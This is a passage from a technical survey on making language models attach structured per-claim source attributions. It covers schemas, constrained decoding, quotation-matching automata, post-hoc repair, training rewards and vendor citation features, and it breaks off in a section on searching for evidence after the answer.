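# Structured Per-Claim Attribution as an Output Format for Language Models: Traceability, Formatting Failures and Answer Quality

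## What a per-claim attribution object is and how a model is made to produce one

Many people now use large language models to answer questions from documents such as contracts, clinical guidelines and web search results. Most systems cite their sources, usually with a number or link at the end of a sentence or paragraph. Structured per-claim attribution requires the model to return, with each claim, a record in a fixed machine-readable form that identifies the source and the passage supporting that claim.

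Developers disagree about how to produce per-claim attribution records and how useful they are. Some want the model to write the records while it answers. Others let it answer in ordinary prose and attach the records afterwards. Sceptics distrust any account a model gives of its own sources, whether during the answer or after it. Another concern is that having to follow a format may make the model's answer worse.

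The purpose of the records is oversight. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, studied deep research agents, which are systems that search the web and write long cited reports from hundreds of pages. Nobody can research every statement in such a report afresh, so a supervisor or checking program must be able to get quickly from a statement to its evidence. They extracted the citations with an ordinary parser, fetched each cited page, and had a language model judge whether the page supported the statement. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the links worked at least 94% of the time, but the cited pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A working link is therefore weak evidence that a reader could confirm the sentence it accompanies. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, add that private users are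 more exposed to this problem than institutions. A public agency can partly make up for misplaced trust with procedure and review, but a person asking about a medication or a tax bill usually can't.

### The parts of the record

A claim is one checkable statement. It is often shorter than a sentence, so "the library closes in March and reopens in April" contains two. Sometimes the cited words leave out part of the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give an answer about penguins in which a citation is attached to the single word "tallest". The full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, and a checker who sees only "tallest" can't tell what to check. For this reason Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, has the model rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, replacing pronouns and filling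 in missing times and places. When rewriting, the model may fill a gap with the wrong name or date.

A source identifier is a short, stable name for a document, such as `file1`. A locator marks where in the document to look. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* lists whole documents, blocks of text and line ranges as units a model might cite, and recommends blocks for most systems because line ranges are harder for models. Other schemes, such as Anthropic's, count characters in plain text files and pages in PDFs. The quoted passage is the evidence, copied word for word.

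In Guan's system, the model returns the claim, a verbatim quotation and a document identifier, and ordinary software searches the document for the quotation to find where it starts and ends. A position would be shorter than a quotation, but according to Guan, models miscount positions and invent spans. OpenAI's guide similarly recommends that the model generally produce the identifier and the surrounding system resolve the locator, because mixing the two too early tends to increase formatting errors.

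An attribution object is the record that ties these parts together for one claim. Researchers use looser terms for related ideas. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found that 75% used the language of citing evidence, 62% of attributing and 13% of quoting, with many using more than one term. The unit of evidence was a whole document in 43% of the papers, a paragraph in 40% and a sentence in 12%, so a record that ties a single claim to a single line is more fine-grained than most of this work.

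### One answer in three formats

Take two short documents with numbered lines.

```text
Source: notice
L1  The Riverside library closes for roof repairs on 3 March.
L2  It will reopen on 14 April if the roof passes inspection.
```

Source: budget
L1  The council approved 220,000 euros for the Riverside roof.
L2  The money comes from the reserve fund.
```

Someone asks what is happening at the Riverside library, and the model replies with three claims. Two of them have support in the documents. The third, about borrowed books, has none. In prose with bracketed numbers the answer might look like this:

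> The Riverside library closes on 3 March. The council has approved 220,000 euros for its roof. Borrowers may keep their books until it reopens (1, 2).

It is hard to tell which claims the citations cover. Onweller and colleagues' parser assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so both documents would count as evidence for all three claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, assigns a citation only to the nearest claim before it, so the two supported claims would have no citation and the unsupported one would have two. Both rules are sensible, and the prose doesn't show which one the model was following.

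Inline markers with quotations remove most of the doubt. Zhang and colleagues ask for markers of roughly this kind, which software can later strip out or turn into clickable numbers:

> The Riverside library closes on 3 March {notice | L1 | "closes for roof repairs on 3 March"}. The council has approved 220,000 euros for its roof {budget | L1 | "approved 220,000 euros for the Riverside roof"}. Borrowers may keep their books until it reopens.

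It is unclear why the third sentence has no marker. The model may have looked for evidence and found none, or it may have left out the marker by mistake. The third format has a place to record the reason. It uses JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields that nearly every programming language can read.

```json
{
  "claims": [
    {
      "claim": "The Riverside library closes on 3 March.",
      "source": "notice",
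      "locator": "L1",
      "quote": "closes for roof repairs on 3 March"
    },
    {
      "claim": "The council has approved 220,000 euros for the Riverside library's roof.",
      "source": "budget",
      "locator": "L1",
      "quote": "approved 220,000 euros for the Riverside roof"
    },
    {
      "claim": "Borrowers may keep their books until the Riverside library reopens.",
      "source": null,
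      "locator": null,
      "quote": null
    }
  ]
}
```

The value `null` means that a field is empty, so a program can count missing sources. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain, their types and their allowed values. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the company's current guide to its schema feature, requires every field to be present and lets the developer permit `null` where a value may be missing. A developer can also restrict a field to a fixed list, so that `source` may only be `notice`, `budget` or `null`. The model writes the fields in the order in which the schema lists them, so putting `quote` before `claim` makes it choose a passage before it words the claim, instead of finding a passage for a claim it has already written.

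### Getting the model to keep to the format

The simplest method is to ask for the format in the prompt, perhaps with the schema and an example, but nothing forces the model to comply. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, another developer guide, lists what can go wrong even with careful prompting: broken syntax, missing fields and values of inconsistent type. Training the model to follow schemas helps. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a model trained this way matched complicated schemas 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark. That model is now old, but a 7% failure rate from any model would cause problems for software that reads thousands of answers a day. OpenAI reached 100% on the same benchmark with constrained decoding.

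Constrained decoding intervenes in the writing itself. A model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws the next token from that distribution. Under a constraint, software first works out which tokens could legally come next. It then sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule in a form equivalent to this:

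P′(t) = P(t) / Z if the format allows token t, and P′(t) = 0 if it does not,

where P(t) is the model's own probability for the token and Z is the sum of P over all the allowed tokens. If the model had put all its probability on allowed tokens anyway, Z is 1 and nothing changes. If it had put none there, Z is 0 and the rule breaks down, so at least one allowed token must have some probability.

Suppose the model has just written `"source":` in the third record of the library answer. For simplicity, each possible value here is a single token. The numbers are invented.

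| Next token | Model's probability | After masking | After masking, if the schema has no `null` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"website"` | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| `"notice"` | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| `"budget"` | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| `null` | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| everything else | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The allowed tokens in the third column had a total probability of 0.50, so Z is 0.50 and each token's probability doubles. The mask removed the most likely token, which named a source that doesn't exist, but the most likely token is now `notice`, which contains nothing about borrowed books. Masking keeps the allowed tokens in their old proportions (`notice` is still three times as likely as `null`), so it can't favour the honest answer, `null`. The output parses in every case, even in the last column, where the developer forgot to permit `null` and the model must attribute the claim to one of two documents that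 don't support it.

The software must recompute the mask after each token. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, an opening brace is legal at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through a field name. The algorithm in *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark for these systems, repeats the same steps for each token: update the constraint with the text so far, compute the mask, run the model, apply the mask, draw a token and append it. It stops when the model draws the end token.

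*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) distinguishes prompting, which only changes how probable a continuation is, from masking, which removes the continuation. The paper limits masking's guarantee to the decoding procedure, so it does not cover whether the text ever finishes or what it means. An answer that hits a length limit halfway through a record is not valid JSON, and OpenAI's guide warns that a refusal may not follow the schema either. OpenAI's older "JSON mode" is a weaker constraint that ensures the output is JSON but not that it has particular fields. Stronger constraints can also restrict the content, for example by using automata that allow only words from the source document inside a quotation.

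Prompting for a format and masking during decoding usually go together, so their effects are easy to confuse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) did not test masking without mentioning the format in the prompt, because it produced incoherent text. A comparison between free prose and constrained JSON therefore changes both the prompt and the decoder. Isolating the mask's effect requires holding the prompt fixed and switching the mask on and off, as Lee and colleagues did.

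The remaining method is to convert the answer afterwards. In two-pass generation, the model answers the question in free text and a second call puts that answer into the required format. In Lee and colleagues' version, the first call doesn't mention the format, and the second may or may not use a mask. Conversion can only rearrange what the first answer contains, so if that answer has no sources, they still have to be found. Finding or repairing the passage once the claim exists is called post-hoc attribution. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, built a repair of this kind after noticing that models often produce quotations that differ from the source by a few words. Their software searches the cited document for the most similar passage, measured as the share of distinct words that the two have in common, with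 a threshold of 0.7. If the library model had written "closes for repairs on 3 March", it would share six of seven distinct words with the true phrase, a score of about 0.86, and the software would restore the missing "roof". The study is one of the few to directly compare format requests, constrained decoding and repair as ways of producing the same record, a document identifier and a verbatim snippet after each claim.

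### Four questions about any attribution

A validator checks mechanically whether an output is *schema-valid*. It rejects the output if the first library record lacks its `locator` field, or if a field contains `"the notice"` where the schema allows only `"notice"`. It may reject the whole answer as a result, even though the error doesn't make any of its claims worse. Conversely, OpenAI says in its guide that outputs matching the schema can still contain mistakes.

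A record can be valid even though the passage it cites does not exist. This would happen if the missing field were restored but the quotation were changed to "closes for six months on 3 March", or if the locator pointed to line 7 of a two-line document. A text search will catch this, provided that someone has defined what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues accept small differences in case and symbols, and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Even an exact match can mislead when the same words occur twice in a document and the software picks the wrong place.

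An attribution can quote a real document exactly and still not fully support its claim. Suppose the claim is "The Riverside library reopens on 14 April" and the quotation is "It will reopen on 14 April if the roof passes inspection". The claim leaves out the condition. A string search can't detect this, so a person or another model has to read both texts, and the verdict may be a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues allow four verdicts: full support, partial support (as in the library example), no support, and contradiction. They put 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines to fourteen models and ran the checks in stages. Anthropic's claude-opus-5 attached verbatim quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but a judging model found that the quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims. Nearly all the rest had partial support.

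This failure is harder to detect when the model shortens the quotation to "It will reopen on 14 April", because the quoted words are still verbatim and now support the claim. A judge who sees only the claim and the quotation will accept the record, and the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study saw only those and the original question. Finding the error requires opening the document, which the quotation was meant to make unnecessary.

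Support is also different from truth. If the clerk who typed the notice got the date wrong, the claim that the library closes on 3 March is fully supported by the notice but false. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, distinguishes truth from support, calling them factuality and attribution. Ozturk and Aydiner similarly note that a complete, signed and verifiable record may describe a wrong answer.

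*Did the model rely on the passage?* The example could fail this test with the record unchanged if the question already contained the date: "I hear Riverside closes on 3 March. What is going on there?" The model may have used the line in the passage, or it may have copied the date from the question and then found a line that agreed with it. The first record is identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, with a citation to a document containing that fact. The model could have learnt this in training and then looked for a document to match, which they call post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

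Testing that last condition requires changing the source, because inspecting the record cannot establish it. For example, someone could change the date in the notice to 10 March, ask again, and see whether the date in the answer changes. A reader who only wants to confirm when the library closes doesn't need this test, because line 1 confirms the date however the model produced its answer. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned with law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that readers may be unable to judge on their own whether a source supports a claim, and may take the citation itself as a sign that the model worked from the text.

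## The case for writing attributions into a schema while answering

A reader who wants to confirm a date needs the source line that contains it. The most direct way to supply that line is to have the model copy it into a record as it answers, while the documents are still in its context. Supporters argue that a required field exposes a missing source, that fixed fields let a program test every claim, and that having to produce evidence for each claim should make the model less likely to make unsupported ones.

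The easiest argument to defend is that a schema exposes missing sources. Software can count the `null` values in a required `source` field, so a supervisor can scan ten thousand answers and send the worst to a person. Asking for citations in the prompt is less reliable. The small models that Yeginbergen and colleagues prompted this way tended to answer yes/no questions without pointing to any document.

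A model can fill a required field with a poor source. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which presents GopherCite, a DeepMind system that had to back each answer with a quotation. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. They think the format encouraged the error. If no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, the model can find a quotation only for the false answer. A schema can permit `null` when there is no good source, but that helps only if the model uses it.

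Fixed fields matter most where nobody can read all the output. Software can check that `notice` is a real document, search it for the quotation, and pass the claim and quotation to a second model that judges support, without having to work out which sentence a bracketed number covers. The judging model is the weak point. *InteGround* (2025), a study of claims that need several interdependent pieces of evidence, found that models checking such claims tended to rationalise from their own knowledge when the evidence was incomplete. A checker of that kind could pass a record because the claim matches the model's own knowledge, even if the quotation doesn't support it. A strict program would also reject true claims that no short quotation can support. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to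 establish.

The idea that the format discourages unsupported claims depends on the order of the fields. GopherCite wrote the claim first, so the probability of its output splits into two factors:

P(claim, quotation | question, documents) = P(claim | question, documents) × P(quotation | claim, question, documents)

The quotation doesn't appear in the first factor, so it can't influence the claim it is supposed to support. Putting the quotation first lets it shape the claim, but the model may still pick a passage to suit a claim it was already going to make. Wallat and colleagues class citations written along with an answer as a form of self-explanation, like a written chain of reasoning, and a self-explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. Menick and colleagues say that their method makes no attempt to guarantee that it does.

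### From GopherCite to ReClaim

GopherCite was an early attempt to make a large model write its evidence in a form that software could parse. Menick and colleagues started from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Their system sent each question to Google Search, showed the model long extracts from the results, and had it write a single string containing a claim in angle brackets, a document title in round brackets and a quotation in square brackets. No suitable training data existed, so they prompted Gopher for tens of thousands of answers in this syntax, paid people to rate them, and trained the model on about 5,000 good ones. After training, about 75% of its quotations were exact without enforcement, and they used constrained decoding to make the rest exact.

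Raters then judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Answers and evidence chosen by human annotators passed on 83.5% of the factual questions. When the system declined questions on which its answers scored badly and attempted only 70% of the total, its pass rate rose above 90% on the factual questions and above 80% on the Reddit questions.

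It is doubtful how much of this success came from the syntax. On the Reddit questions, Gopher with only a few examples in its prompt and enforced quotations passed 20.7% of the time. When Gopher wrote only the claim and software then picked the most similar stretch of the source, it passed 42.1% of the time. The comparison isn't clean, because the second method chose among eight attempts by word overlap. Still, an exact quotation in the right place was clearly not enough for an answer to pass. Menick and colleagues also found it better to have the model write the claim and software pick the quotation when they prepared training examples for the longer answers. Training on rated answers raised the pass rate of the claim-and-quotation format to 36.4%, reinforcement learning raised it to 46.3%, and picking the best of sixteen answers with a model of the raters' preferences raised it to 66.9%.

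Later systems differ in how much they cite, how precisely, and in what order. GopherCite supported a whole answer with one quotation. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, attach a record to every sentence, naming the documents and sentences behind it and labelling each link as quotation, compression or inference. A checker can use the label to decide whether to look for the same words or follow an argument. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that selects evidence before writing, so that the attribution is a by-product, and reports that its short attributions cut fact-checking time by almost half. Of the approaches using external sources that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 58% retrieve documents before the model writes and 18% look for evidence afterwards.

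ReClaim, the system of Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Every Sentence*, takes the evidence-first order furthest. It alternates between two separately trained models:

1. The reference model reads the question, all the retrieved passages and the answer so far, and copies out one or more source sentences.
2. The claim model reads those sentences, along with the earlier evidence and claims, and writes the next part of the answer. It doesn't see the rest of the passages.
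3. The reference model takes over again, until the answer is complete.

This is a much stronger version of the argument about discouraging unsupported claims. The claim model can still use what it learned in training, but it can't take a fact from a passage that wasn't selected. With Llama3-8B as the base for both models, an automatic judge found that the evidence supported an average of 90.7% of claims across three question sets. Xia and colleagues also trained a single Llama3-8B to write evidence and claims in one pass, with access to every passage. That model also wrote the evidence first and could quote only exact sentences, but its average was about 69%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from restricting the claim model's input and training it for that job, and an ordinary schema does neither.

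The 90.7% may be somewhat too high, because Xia and colleagues used the same kind of judge to filter the training data. Answer accuracy was also 6% lower than a ChatGPT baseline's, and writing out the evidence often more than doubled the length of the output. Xia and colleagues add that the method works poorly for questions whose answers combine several sources or need a chain of reasoning.

### What software can enforce

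As the library example showed, constrained decoding can fix the fields of a record and restrict `source` to a closed list of documents. citeformer's *Guarantees*, the documentation of a software library for this purpose, explains that where this is enforced depends on the model. The library masks the tokens itself when the model runs on the developer's own machine. With OpenAI, Gemini or Mistral models, the provider enforces the schema, and outsiders can't inspect how. With Anthropic's models, the library relies on the company's own citation feature. In one test, a prompt demanded citations to sources 7 and 8 when there were only six. The unconstrained model complied every time, but constrained decoding made those citations impossible. When a citation is required after every sentence, citeformer by default cuts sentences off at 240 characters, sometimes in the middle of a clause, to keep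 small models from stalling.

Exact quotation needs an automaton, a small program that switches between a few states when certain tokens appear. GopherCite's had seven states, including separate ones for the gaps between fields. Yeginbergen and colleagues' version tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document identifier or a quotation. It allows any token in a claim but only document names in an identifier. In a quotation, each new token must continue a stretch of text that occurs in the source.

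This example reuses the library notice: "The Riverside library closes for roof repairs on 3 March. It will reopen on 14 April if the roof passes inspection." Someone asks when the library reopens, and the model gets the date wrong. For simplicity, each word is one token and a quotation must have at least three words.

| State | Written so far in this field | Legal next tokens | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
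| Claim | The library reopens on 3 March. | any | marker that opens the citation |
| Identifier | (nothing) | `notice`, `budget` | `notice` |
| Quotation | (nothing) | any word in the notice | on |
| Quotation | on | 3, 14 | 3 |
| Quotation | on 3 | March | March |
| Quotation | on 3 March | full stop, closing marker | closing marker |
| Claim | (nothing) | any | end of answer |

The automaton keeps a list of the places in the notice that match the quotation so far. "On" occurs twice, so two continuations are allowed, and choosing "3" leaves only one place. If the model had started its quotation with "reopen", the mask would have forced it to continue with "on 14", and the quotation would have contradicted the claim in the record.

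Every token in this record was allowed, the source exists and the quotation is exact, but the claim is false because the library closes on 3 March. Longer quotations make such errors easier to spot. Yeginbergen and colleagues require at least 20 characters, which would extend this one to "roof repairs on 3 March". ReClaim stores the source sentences in a prefix tree, where sentences with the same opening words share a path, and the model must follow a path to its end. The model would therefore have had to quote the whole first sentence, including the word "closes", but neither this rule nor the 20-character minimum would have changed the claim.

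A mask cannot ensure that the cited evidence supports a claim, because it only compares strings. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-5 produced correctly formatted records 99.85% of the time but scored only 17.88 out of 100 for choosing the right evidence. This strict measure requires the document, sentence and label to all match an expert-checked reference, so a different sentence that supports the claim equally well counts as an error. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.92 on the same measure with correct formatting every time, so monitoring only the format would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

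### Attributions as training signals

Training can improve how well evidence supports a claim, which masks can't do, and structured records make that training easier because a program can separate each claim from its evidence and score the pair. GopherCite's designers used this in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They subtracted a penalty from the score for malformed quotations, titles that weren't in the prompt, quotations that didn't match the source, and fields that were empty or too short. The rest of the score came from a model trained on 33,242 human comparisons. That model was given the chosen quotation but not the whole document, to match what users would see, so it couldn't penalise a quotation for leaving out an important condition in the next line.

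Good examples of cited answers are hard to obtain. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes one solution, in which a small model first learns to imitate ChatGPT's citations and then trains further with separate rewards for different aspects of the answer. *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar two-stage method, DecompTune. This method is post-hoc, meaning it finds evidence for an answer that already exists, but developers could use the same rewards for records that a model writes while answering.

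The model first splits the answer into parts. In one example, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and the answer is "Yes, both were American." No single sentence in the documents supports this. The model reasons that it needs one sentence about each man, then writes the two facts as separate units and attaches a quotation to each. Even without training, splitting raised GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the reference citations from 0.61 to 0.75 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.48 on questions about research papers.

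In the supervised stage, Balasubramaniam and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on about 90,000 examples. Another model had written the reasoning in these examples with the correct citations already supplied. The reinforcement stage used GRPO, a method that draws several outputs for the same input and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The basic rewards were:

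- **Format:** 1 if the output follows the required layout, otherwise 0.
- **Validity:** the share of cited passages that occur word for word in the documents.
- **Accuracy:** |C ∩ R| / ((1 − α)|C| + α|R|), where C is the set of passages the model cites, R is the set of reference citations, and α is 0.75.

The value of α means that a missing citation lowers the reward more than an extra one does. If the reference has four passages and the model cites two of them, the accuracy reward is 2 / (0.5 + 3), or about 0.57. If the reference has two and the model cites both and two others, the reward is 2 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.8. With α at 0.5, both cases would score 0.67. Because a single wrong character could reduce these rewards to zero, Balasubramaniam and colleagues gave partial credit for near matches.

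They measured agreement with the reference citations on four datasets. On six datasets, they also had GPT-4.1 judge whether each citation supported some part of the answer and whether the citations together supported the whole answer. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Agreement with reference | Each citation supports | Together they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted in several calls | 0.407 | 0.619 | 0.565 |
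| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training only | 0.404 | 0.629 | 0.439 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both stages | 0.642 | 0.712 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, both stages | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.738 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.608 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.501 | 0.819 | 0.692 |

Reinforcement learning produced nearly all the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter model, although the supervised stage let it do in one call what had taken several. Both trained models agreed with the reference more often than the larger commercial models, which are now old. This advantage mostly disappeared when citations were judged on whether they supported the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4's individual citations were clearly better. This is probably because the models learned from the accuracy reward which sentences the datasets' annotators tended to choose, as well as which sentences support an answer.

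The validity reward was also needed to keep quotations exact. The share of exact quotations stayed close to 100% with the reward, but started high and fell quickly during training without it, perhaps because the accuracy reward gave credit for near matches. An automaton would guarantee exact quotations without using any of the training signal, but it wouldn't teach the model which passage to quote.

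A reward can also test support directly, without reference citations. *Think&Cite* (2024) uses a model to judge whether one text follows from another. A sentence scores 1 for recall if its cited passages together entail it. A citation scores 1 for precision if the passages together entail the sentence but would not without that citation. The precision score discourages padding, but if two cited passages each entail the sentence on their own, both score zero because neither is necessary.

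Wei and colleagues applied reference-matching rewards to a model that writes its records while answering. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples, then used reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for similarity to a reference answer and one for matching the reference evidence. The model's evidence score rose from 32.53 with prompting to 50.48 after supervised training, but only to 51.21 after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from supervised training. When they kept only the evidence reward, the evidence score rose to 60.32, but the answers got worse. Their word overlap with the reference answers fell from 42.22 to 24.60.

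## The case for answering in free text and adding attributions afterwards

A model that fills in a schema while answering must solve the problem, word the answer for a reader, divide it into claims, find evidence for each one, and copy names and quotations without breaking the syntax. It does all this in one stream of tokens, where an early choice limits what can follow. Supporters of free text think these tasks compete, so they want the model to do as little formatting as possible and software to build the attribution objects.

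Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formatting and reasoning draw on the same limited capacity, so a format reduces accuracy more when the task leaves less capacity to spare. A strong model can fill in a detailed schema on an easy problem without losing accuracy. On a hard problem, a weaker model may run out of tokens before it finishes, or reason worse even with tokens to spare. Longer instructions could also explain the loss, so Fan wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON prompt, such as the known values and a check of each step, but imposed no syntax. The two weaker models tested this way lost more accuracy from the JSON than from the extra instructions. Fan recommends having the model reason first and formatting the answer afterwards.

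Lee and colleagues give the same advice for a related reason. They found that asking for a format in the prompt did more harm than enforcing it during decoding, so a better decoder would not fix most of the problem.

Even if formatting doesn't make a model's answers worse, there is little reason to have it write most of a record. Once the model has stated that the Riverside library closes on 3 March and pointed to line 1 of the notice, software can look up the quotation and its position without miscopying them. Each field the model writes is another opportunity for error. Separating the steps also means that the answer still exists if the software can't build a record, and the developer can retry only the last step or give it to a cheaper model.

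The designs below start with those in which the answering model still marks its sources and end with those in which it only answers.

### Markers that software resolves

In OpenAI's design, the model writes ordinary prose and adds a short marker after each supported statement. The marker consists of an opening character, the word "cite", a separator, a source identifier and a closing character. With visible characters in place of OpenAI's special ones, the library answer might look like this:

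> The Riverside library closes on 3 March. {cite: notice1} The council has approved 220,000 euros for its roof. {cite: budget1}

The developer has given each line its own identifier, so `notice1` refers to the first line of the notice and the model doesn't need to write a locator. OpenAI recommends the same approach for blocks of text. Software finds each marker, notes where it starts and ends, looks up the identifier and replaces the marker with a link or a record. OpenAI's sample code removes the markers from last to first, so that deleting one doesn't shift the positions of those not yet removed.

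OpenAI advises developers to use its citation markers because they closely match the ones in its models' training. It warns that unfamiliar formats cause more citation errors, especially at low reasoning effort, when the model has little budget for recovering from a formatting mistake, and on complex tasks, when it spends most of its reasoning on the task itself. This is close to Fan's argument, although OpenAI gives no figures. But OpenAI also trains its models to follow JSON schemas, so its warning is a better argument against inventing a citation syntax than against structure in general.

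A developer who wants one attribution per claim has to change some of OpenAI's defaults. Its main sample prompt puts citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, so it is again unclear which claims they cover. The sample parser checks that an identifier contains only permitted characters, but not that the source exists, so it would accept `notice9`. It also ignores malformed markers, and the clean-up code removes only markers that the parser has recognised, so a malformed marker would stay in the text that the user sees.

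### Anthropic's citations feature

Anthropic takes over more of this work. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the current developer documentation, the process has four steps:

1. The developer supplies the documents and turns citations on for all of them.
2. Anthropic's software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Developers who want larger or smaller units can supply their own blocks.
3. The model answers, writing its citations in a compact internal format.
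4. The interface converts that output into blocks of text, each with a list of any citations that support it.

For the library question, part of the response might look like this, with some fields left out:

```json
[
  {
    "text": "The Riverside library closes on 3 March.",
    "citations": [
      {
        "cited_text": "The Riverside library closes for roof repairs on 3 March. ",
        "document_index": 0,
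        "start_char_index": 0,
        "end_char_index": 58
      }
    ]
  },
  {
    "text": " Borrowers may keep their books until it reopens."
  }
]
```

The software, not the model, copies `cited_text` from the document, so the quotation is exact, and Anthropic doesn't charge for it as output. The feature can also point only to documents that the developer supplied. Anthropic (2025) reported in its announcement that recall was up to 15% better than with most developers' own citation systems. One customer, the financial software company Endex, reported that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero. Both figures concern older models, and neither measures how often the cited sentence supports the claim.

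The smallest unit that the model can cite in plain text or a PDF is a sentence, and Anthropic's software returns the whole sentence. In the earlier library example, this would stop the model from cutting the condition about the roof inspection out of its quotation. The model could still leave out a condition in the next sentence.

A block of text can contain more than one claim. Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a set of worked examples for developers, includes a customer-support answer in which one block contains two sentences and two citations. A person can easily match the quotations to the sentences, but the record doesn't show which belongs to which. In another example, one quotation covers a list of four items. Developers who need one record per claim would have to ask for shorter statements or divide the blocks themselves.

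citeformer's *ADR-013* (2026), a design note for the software library described earlier, explains why the exact quotation is worth keeping. A program that checks support can compare the claim with the cited span instead of the whole document, where unrelated passages may mislead it. At the time of the note, the other providers' models gave the library only a source number. If the number of quotations from Anthropic doesn't match the number of markers in the answer, citeformer leaves the quotation fields empty, because attaching quotations to the wrong claims would be worse than having none.

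Many developers want both Anthropic's citations and JSON output that matches their own schema, but they can't get both from one request. Anthropic's guide to structured outputs lists the two features as incompatible, and the API returns an error if a request uses both. Citations have to appear between pieces of text, and a strict JSON schema leaves no room for them.

Asking for JSON in the prompt, without enforcing it, doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic advises against prompts that demand only JSON, because the request will succeed but the response may contain few or no citations. Anthropic gave a similar warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, which was unlikely to cite inside a requested structure unless the prompt explicitly asked for citations there. Its current advice is to ask for one line per field:

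```text
closing_date: 3 March
roof_budget: 220,000 euros
```

The developer's code then joins the returned blocks into lines and attaches each block's citations to every line that contains part of its text. It splits each line at the first colon and discards lines whose field names it doesn't recognise. It also checks that every field has a value and at least one citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither. If a single block covers both lines above, both fields get all its citations, so the code could cite the sentence about the closing date as evidence for the roof budget.

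Anthropic's advice applies the free-text view by having the model write something close to prose and ordinary code produce the structured object. The developer loses the guarantee that every field will be present, but gets quotations the model can't have altered.

### Repairing quotations that are nearly right

Where the model has to write the quotation itself, software can correct small copying errors afterwards, as in the repair by Yeginbergen and colleagues described earlier. For two texts with the sets of distinct words A and B, their measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

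J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In one of their examples, the source sentence is about "culturally responsible learning environments", and the model wrote "responsive" instead of "responsible". The two versions share 13 of the 15 distinct words that appear in either, so their similarity is 13/15, or about 0.87. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so the software substitutes the original sentence. Under their constrained method, the same slip would have made the model start again with more randomness in its choice of words. The model may have got "responsive" from the document itself, which also contains the phrase with that word, apparently as a heading.

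The threshold is stricter for short quotations. If the model replaces one word in a passage of n distinct words, the similarity is (n − 1)/(n + 1). The passage therefore needs at least six distinct words to reach 0.7 after one replacement, and at least twelve after two. The method also depends on the model naming the right document, because the software doesn't search the others.

Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. Suppose the model claims that the library will not reopen on 14 April, and quotes the notice as "It will not reopen on 14 April if the roof passes inspection". The false quotation adds only "not" to the 11 distinct words of the real sentence, so the similarity is 11/12, or about 0.92. The software would remove "not" from the quotation but leave it in the claim. A reader comparing the two would notice the contradiction. A program that only looks for exact quotations would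 accept the repaired record, although it would have rejected the original.

### Searching for evidence after the answer

A system can also use generate-then-retrieve, in which the answering model doesn't cite anything. In the version that Yeginbergen and colleagues used for comparison, Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, first answers the question. Software then splits the answer and the documents into sentences and searches for the best evidence for each sentence of the answer, using both BM25 and an embedding model. BM25 scores sentences by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers even if their words differ.

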